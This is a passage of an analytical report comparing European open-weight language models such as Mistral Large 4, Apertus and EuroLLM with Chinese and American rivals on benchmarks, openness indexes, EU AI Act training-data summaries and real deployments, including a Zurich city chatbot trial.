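Large 4 could accurately have been called "joint best" at coding on 29 October. Mistral's charts compare it with Kimi K3, but Moonshot released the weights of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Kimi has probably since taken the lead in coding as well, because K3.1 Pro is 20 points ahead of Large 4 on the general index. Coding counts for a quarter of that index, so if K3.1 Pro were no better at coding, it would need an average lead of about 27 points on everything else, which is possible but unlikely.

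Inkling 2 Small is a closer match for Large 4. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports 25% on FrontierCode and 13% on Terminal-Bench, so the American model is better than Large 4 at writing changes that a maintainer would accept but much worse at working in a terminal. With the two tests weighted as they are in the general index, Large 4 scores about 28% and Inkling about 20%. The comparison is rough because Mistral's figures may come from different agent software, but Inkling's overall lead probably comes from outside coding. A European firm that wants a Western open-weight model mainly to write software still has good reason to choose Large 4.

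### Whether the gap is shrinking

Mistral's models once ranked much closer to the top. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, and its page *Mistral Large* ranks that closed model third of the 43 models tracked when it was released in February 2024. Large 2 came fourth of 68 that July, and an update to it came eleventh of 93 in November, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)*.

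The comparison since then depends on the Artificial Analysis index, which has changed several times, so only scores from the same period are comparable. For example, Medium 3.5 scored 39 in April 2026, while the far stronger Large 4 preview scored 38 in October. The table shows Mistral's best or largest open-weight model alongside the leading open-weight model at each point.

| Period | Mistral | Leading open-weight model | Gap |
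|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Large 3: 23 | GLM-4.7: 42 | 19 |
| April 2026 | Medium 3.5: 39 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro: 54 | 15 |
| End of October 2026 | Large 4: 26 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 33 | 7 |
| Late November 2026 | Large 4: 26 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 20 |

The GLM-4.7 score comes from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the Large 3 score comes from an Artificial Analysis post that OKX reproduces. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives the leading scores for April, and LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5* gives Mistral's.

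Gaps measured on different versions of the index are not directly comparable, but the direction is clear enough. Mistral had been catching up for most of the year, until a single Chinese release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, undid that progress within a week. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an outlier, though. Mistral trails the next-best Chinese model, Tencent's Hy4, by 9 points, which is still a smaller gap than in April.

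Mistral has also improved quickly on its own earlier work. Medium 3.5 scores 5 on the current index, while Large 4, which came six months later, scores 26. Much of this gain probably comes from size, since Medium 3.5 has only 128 billion parameters. Mistral expects more reinforcement learning to raise Large 4's scores further, but the last three weeks of that training added 1 point on the general index, about as much as the improvement on Terminal-Bench would add by itself.

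### English tests and the missing public models

The Intelligence Index is mainly in English, so these scores don't measure how well Large 4 performs in other languages, such as Latvian. Mistral says its training data covered more than 160 languages, including all 24 official EU languages, but there appear to be no published multilingual test scores for the model. Earlier Mistral models are a poor guide because their multilingual results were mixed. The 24-billion-parameter model did very well on the translated tests, while Large 3 did badly in Irish and Maltese dialogue games.

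Artificial Analysis has a separate Multilingual Index, based on about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages. Only six of those are official EU languages, all widely spoken: English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model works well in a smaller EU language such as Estonian.

Artificial Analysis' general comparison lists a dozen open-weight models, but not EuroLLM, Apertus or Prelude. All three are too small for its *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which lists a dozen models, all Chinese, and therefore leaves out Large 4 as well.

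The public models are badly suited to these tests. Prelude is only a base model, and EuroLLM-22B's context window of 32,768 tokens is far smaller than the roughly 152,000 tokens Inkling 2 Mini writes per task. Apertus 1.5 has a large enough context window and a reasoning mode, but its weak mathematics results make a high score unlikely. Mistral's 128-billion-parameter model scores 5 on the index, which leaves almost no room below it to separate good small models from poor ones.

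## Openness, legal compliance and use in practice

The public European models do much better on openness and documentation than on benchmarks. Apertus is one of the most open language models, and its developers describe its training data far more fully than Google, DeepSeek or Mistral describe theirs. There is less evidence that people find the models useful. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate documents, but in a Zurich city chatbot, Apertus gave fewer good answers than a small closed model from OpenAI and cost more per token.

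### How open the models are

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index. Its founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), treat openness as a matter of degree. Their framework has 14 criteria covering what a developer has released, how well the developer has documented it and how freely people can use it. The criteria include the weights, the training data, the training code, a peer-reviewed paper and the licence. For each criterion, the researchers record the public evidence they find.

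In August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index had 123 entries, apparently listed from most to least open, though without scores. YuLan-Mini, a small model from a Beijing university, is first, so full openness is not unique to European models. Apertus is second, OLMo fourth and EuroLLM 14th. DeepSeek V3.2 is 74th, Gemma 83rd, Llama 4 86th, Mistral Large 3 96th and Qwen 118th.

Small differences in position mean little, since OLMo was one place ahead of Apertus in April. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* does give scores, and Apertus 70B and OLMo 3.1 32B share first place with several other models, at 89 out of 100. Both earned 16 of 18 points, losing two because the licences on their training data require users to credit the source. Nvidia's partly open Nemotron 3.5 Super is only one point behind, with 15 of 18.

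EuroLLM's 14th place in the European Open Source AI Index may be too low, because its entry doesn't mention the pretraining web dataset and modified training software that the developers list among their releases in *EuroLLM-22B*. The index credits the developers with describing their pretraining data and publishing their instruction data, but found no peer-reviewed paper or datasheet (a structured description of a dataset).

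The index is also fairly lenient about data. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) explains that a developer can satisfy the criterion by doing any one of the following: listing the sources, giving the exact mixture, describing the filtering or publishing the full dataset. An "open-data" model may therefore lack the filtering method that a researcher needs to repeat the training, or the sources or data that a novelist needs to look for a copied book.

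Mistral Large 3 ranks low on openness despite its permissive licence. The *Mistral Large 3* entry in the European Open Source AI Index records no information about the model's pretraining data. Liesenfeld (2025) accuses Mistral of "open-washing" and argues that Europe needs usable data more than further open weights, but accepts that the model fills a performance gap and helps organisations keep their own data local. For a hospital that only wants to run a good model on its own servers, those benefits may matter more than the missing data.

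OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* concludes that China now leads open-source AI, citing DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. That conclusion is reasonable if open weights are enough to count as open source, but all three rank far below Apertus on the Radboud list.

OLMo is the strongest argument against choosing a European model for its openness, because it is also fully open and beats the European public models on most English tests. It also has a peer-reviewed paper, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry. Apertus and EuroLLM combine openness with good performance in European languages, which OLMo translates into much less well.

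Openness doesn't make a model fair. Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. Researchers can search its training data for the causes, but they still have to find a way to remove them.

### What developers must disclose under the AI Act

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data, but not the data itself. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which requires them to list large public datasets, describe private ones, and name their web crawlers and the sites they crawled. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this should help copyright holders judge whether a developer respected the conditions for mining their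 work.

Kalra (2025) explains in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains* that open-source developers need not keep the technical documentation the Act requires of others, unless their model poses a systemic risk. They must still follow the copyright rules and publish a summary.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures, but many developers do not meet even that standard. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most summaries were too vague for copyright holders to act on. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, grades each summary on transparency and usefulness. Its *Methodology* defines transparency as giving information clearly, accurately and consistently, and usefulness as letting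 people understand the training and take action.

The table gives the grades from early December 2026, with the percentages from AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | Swiss AI Initiative | A (90) | A+ (97) |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ (86) | A+ (96) |
| Bielik 11B v3 | SpeakLeash (Poland) | B+ (89) | C+ (71) |
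| PLLuM 12B | Polish digital ministry | B+ (86) | C+ (68) |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia (US) | B (75) | C+ (73) |
| Inkling Small | Thinking Machines (US) | C+ (67) | C+ (69) |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral (France) | C (54) | C (58) |
| Gemma 4 | Google (US) | C+ (61) | C (53) |
| Hy3 | Tencent (China) | C+ (65) | C (52) |
| Muse Spark | Meta (US) | C (53) | D+ (48) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek (China) | D+ (43) | D+ (41) |

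Apertus is far ahead of the big companies' models, but two American companies beat Mistral on both measures, so being European doesn't explain Apertus's lead. AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* evaluation criticises a similar Mistral summary for omitting the crawled sites and a full list of large public datasets. DeepSeek scored zero for its section on crawled data, and Google scored almost nothing for its section on public datasets.

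AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page has no grades for EuroLLM, OLMo, Qwen, Kimi or Mistral Large 4. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out the grading framework in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The lab's grades are not fully independent of the openness index, because Blankvoort works on both.

Apertus 1.5 started with much lower grades. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* evaluation from 5 August gave it C for transparency and C+ for usefulness. The developers had said they used web crawlers but gave no details, so that section scored close to zero. It now scores 80 for transparency and 100 for usefulness. The lab invites developers to send in updated summaries, so the Apertus team probably supplied the missing details.

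Developers can earn a good grade by describing their data well, even if they had no right to use some of it. The Apertus team has become more careful about this distinction. In June 2026 the project's home page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, promised a model "Compliant at Scale" and "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". The newer page, *Open weights, open data, open science*, says "Responsible at Scale" and lists the safeguards without mentioning the Act. The new wording is easier to defend because regulators and courts decide what is compliant.

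### Opt-outs applied to old text

The EU's copyright directive lets owners opt out of text mining, but it is less clear whether an opt-out covers pages crawled years earlier. The Apertus developers resolved this in the owners' favor by applying recent opt-outs to old crawls. A newspaper that first blocked the crawlers in 2024 would also have its articles from 2015 removed.

This goes further than obeying today's crawling rules, but it doesn't protect everyone. The developers checked only the largest sites, and the files they used record the wishes of a site's owner, not of each author. If someone had copied an article to another site that allowed crawling, the copy could have stayed in the training data. Blankvoort also warns that datasets with open licences can contain copyrighted material. An author who opts out after training cannot change a model that people have already downloaded.

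The removals cut the text by less than a tenth. Nobody has trained a full-size Apertus with the removed text included, so its effect on the scores is unknown. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds on Apertus, expects relying on verifiable public data to reduce quality slightly. A slight loss cannot explain why Apertus 1.5 70B trails Gemma 4 by 18 points on general knowledge.

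### Downloads and deployments

Users had downloaded Apertus from Hugging Face more than four million times by its first anniversary, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. The difference is very large, even though Meta's figure covers many models over two years.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company might download a model once and serve thousands of people with it, while an automated test system might download the same files every night. A member of the Apertus team told the IT company ti&m that the team cannot fully track how people use an open model. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred adapted versions.

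Ticino's use of Apertus is the clearest success. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how Artificialy trained the 8-billion-parameter Apertus further for translation between Switzerland's official languages and others, such as Romanian and Ukrainian. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages. This fits the benchmark evidence, in which the public models do best at translation. The case shows that Apertus is good enough for the job, but nobody has published a comparison of Ticino's translator with a Gemma or EuroLLM model that had the same extra training, so it is unclear whether Apertus is the best choice.

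Other users have similar needs. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court is running a pilot. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs Apertus on its own machines to prepare local political news and search years of parliamentary transcripts. EPFL reports that the journalists use it to find politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements. Samuel Hufschmid, an editor there, values knowing what the newsroom is building on.

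Public teams get little feedback from ordinary users, while commercial developers collect a lot of it. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Swiss company Proton will help by sharing voluntary feedback from users of its assistant, Lumo. Lumo comes last on the Radboud openness list.

### The Zurich chatbot test

ZüriCityGPT answers questions about Zurich by searching official pages on the city's website for relevant passages and giving them to a language model, which writes the answer. Liip, the agency that built the chatbot, runs two versions. The main one uses GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and the other began using Apertus 1.5 70B the day after its release.

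On 7 August 2026 one person asked both the same 20 questions. Liip's software scored each answer from 1 to 6 and counted scores above 3 as good. It also measured faithfulness, where a higher score means the answer sticks more closely to the supplied passages. Liip published the same measures for 25 questions from real users and for all traffic on each site.

| Questions | Average: Apertus | Average: Luna | Good: Apertus | Good: Luna | Faithfulness: Apertus | Faithfulness: Luna |
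|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 test questions | 4.70 | 5.15 | 75% | 95% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 25 matched user questions | 4.92 | 5.08 | 76% | 92% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| All traffic (287 Apertus, 216 Luna) | 3.99 | 4.81 | 59% | 87% | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Luna scored higher on six of the 20 test questions, Apertus scored higher on two, and they tied on 12. Luna's average score was 0.45 points higher, but that gap could easily be luck. Based on how much the results varied between questions, chance would typically shift it by about 0.4 points. Luna scored 1 when asked in German who it was, and without that question the gap would grow to 0.74 points.

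The results from all the traffic are less likely to be due to chance, but people asked the two sites different questions. Liip concludes that the answers are equally good on most questions, which is true of the matched tests. In real use, though, about 40% of the Apertus site's answers fell short of good, compared with 13% of Luna's, and a city deciding whether to switch would have to consider that difference.

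Liip warns that this isn't a scientific benchmark or a clean comparison of the two models. The versions use different search models, and Apertus received only half as much text from the city's pages because its tokens cost about four times as much. When someone asked how many people live in Zurich, the search ranked old statistics from 2010 to 2013 too highly, and Apertus gave the wrong date for its figure. A better language model might have noticed the problem, but it couldn't have used pages that the search didn't supply.

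The Apertus version of the chatbot was built around a Swiss language model but used a Chinese search model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, to find the city's documents. Liip blames the search component for some of the worst answers. The dependence is mild, but it shows that using a sovereign language model does not make the whole service sovereign.

When asked for the mayor's name, Apertus 1.0 gave the name of the previous mayor, Corine Mauch, while Apertus 1.5 replied that the passages didn't contain the name. A benchmark average could hide this change. The score for this question fell from 3 to 2, although many residents would prefer a refusal to a wrong name. Refusals like this help explain why the share of answers scoring above 2 fell from 100% to 85% between versions, even though the share of good answers rose from 65% to 75%.

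### Critics and defenders after a year

Some early users called Apertus "unusable", Swissinfo reports. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip, an agency that has put substantial work into Apertus, says the agency hasn't used the model in client projects because it "wasn't ready yet", and that it is too early to tell whether version 1.5 will change that.

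Lavrovsky replies that Apertus is a foundation for others to adapt and was never meant to rival ChatGPT. Binaghi says Artificialy uses it "because it's a good model" and often prefers it for translating sensitive documents. Artificialy earns money from Apertus projects, so it has an interest in praising the model, but it also admits that Apertus trails other open-weight models on multi-step tasks.

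The two companies disagree less than it seems, because they used the model for different tasks. Artificialy mainly praises translation, where further training made a small Apertus useful, while Liip needed a general model that could answer varied questions from documents without inventing anything. Their experience is useful because it reveals costs, search failures and refusals that exam-style tests miss. It is not a basis for ranking Apertus against Gemma or Qwen, because neither company has published a trial in which only the language model changed. Published cases probably also lean towards successes, since organisations have little reason to announce that they tried a model and abandoned it.

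*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) recommends judging publicly funded projects partly by voluntary adoption and user satisfaction. Whether adoption is voluntary matters because a public office might use a national model for political reasons. Lavrovsky acknowledges that it is still unclear how much real use and value Apertus has produced, and that its large share of Switzerland's public computing resources is controversial. A count of organisations that tried several open-weight models, chose Apertus and were still using it a year later would help to settle both points, but nobody has published one.
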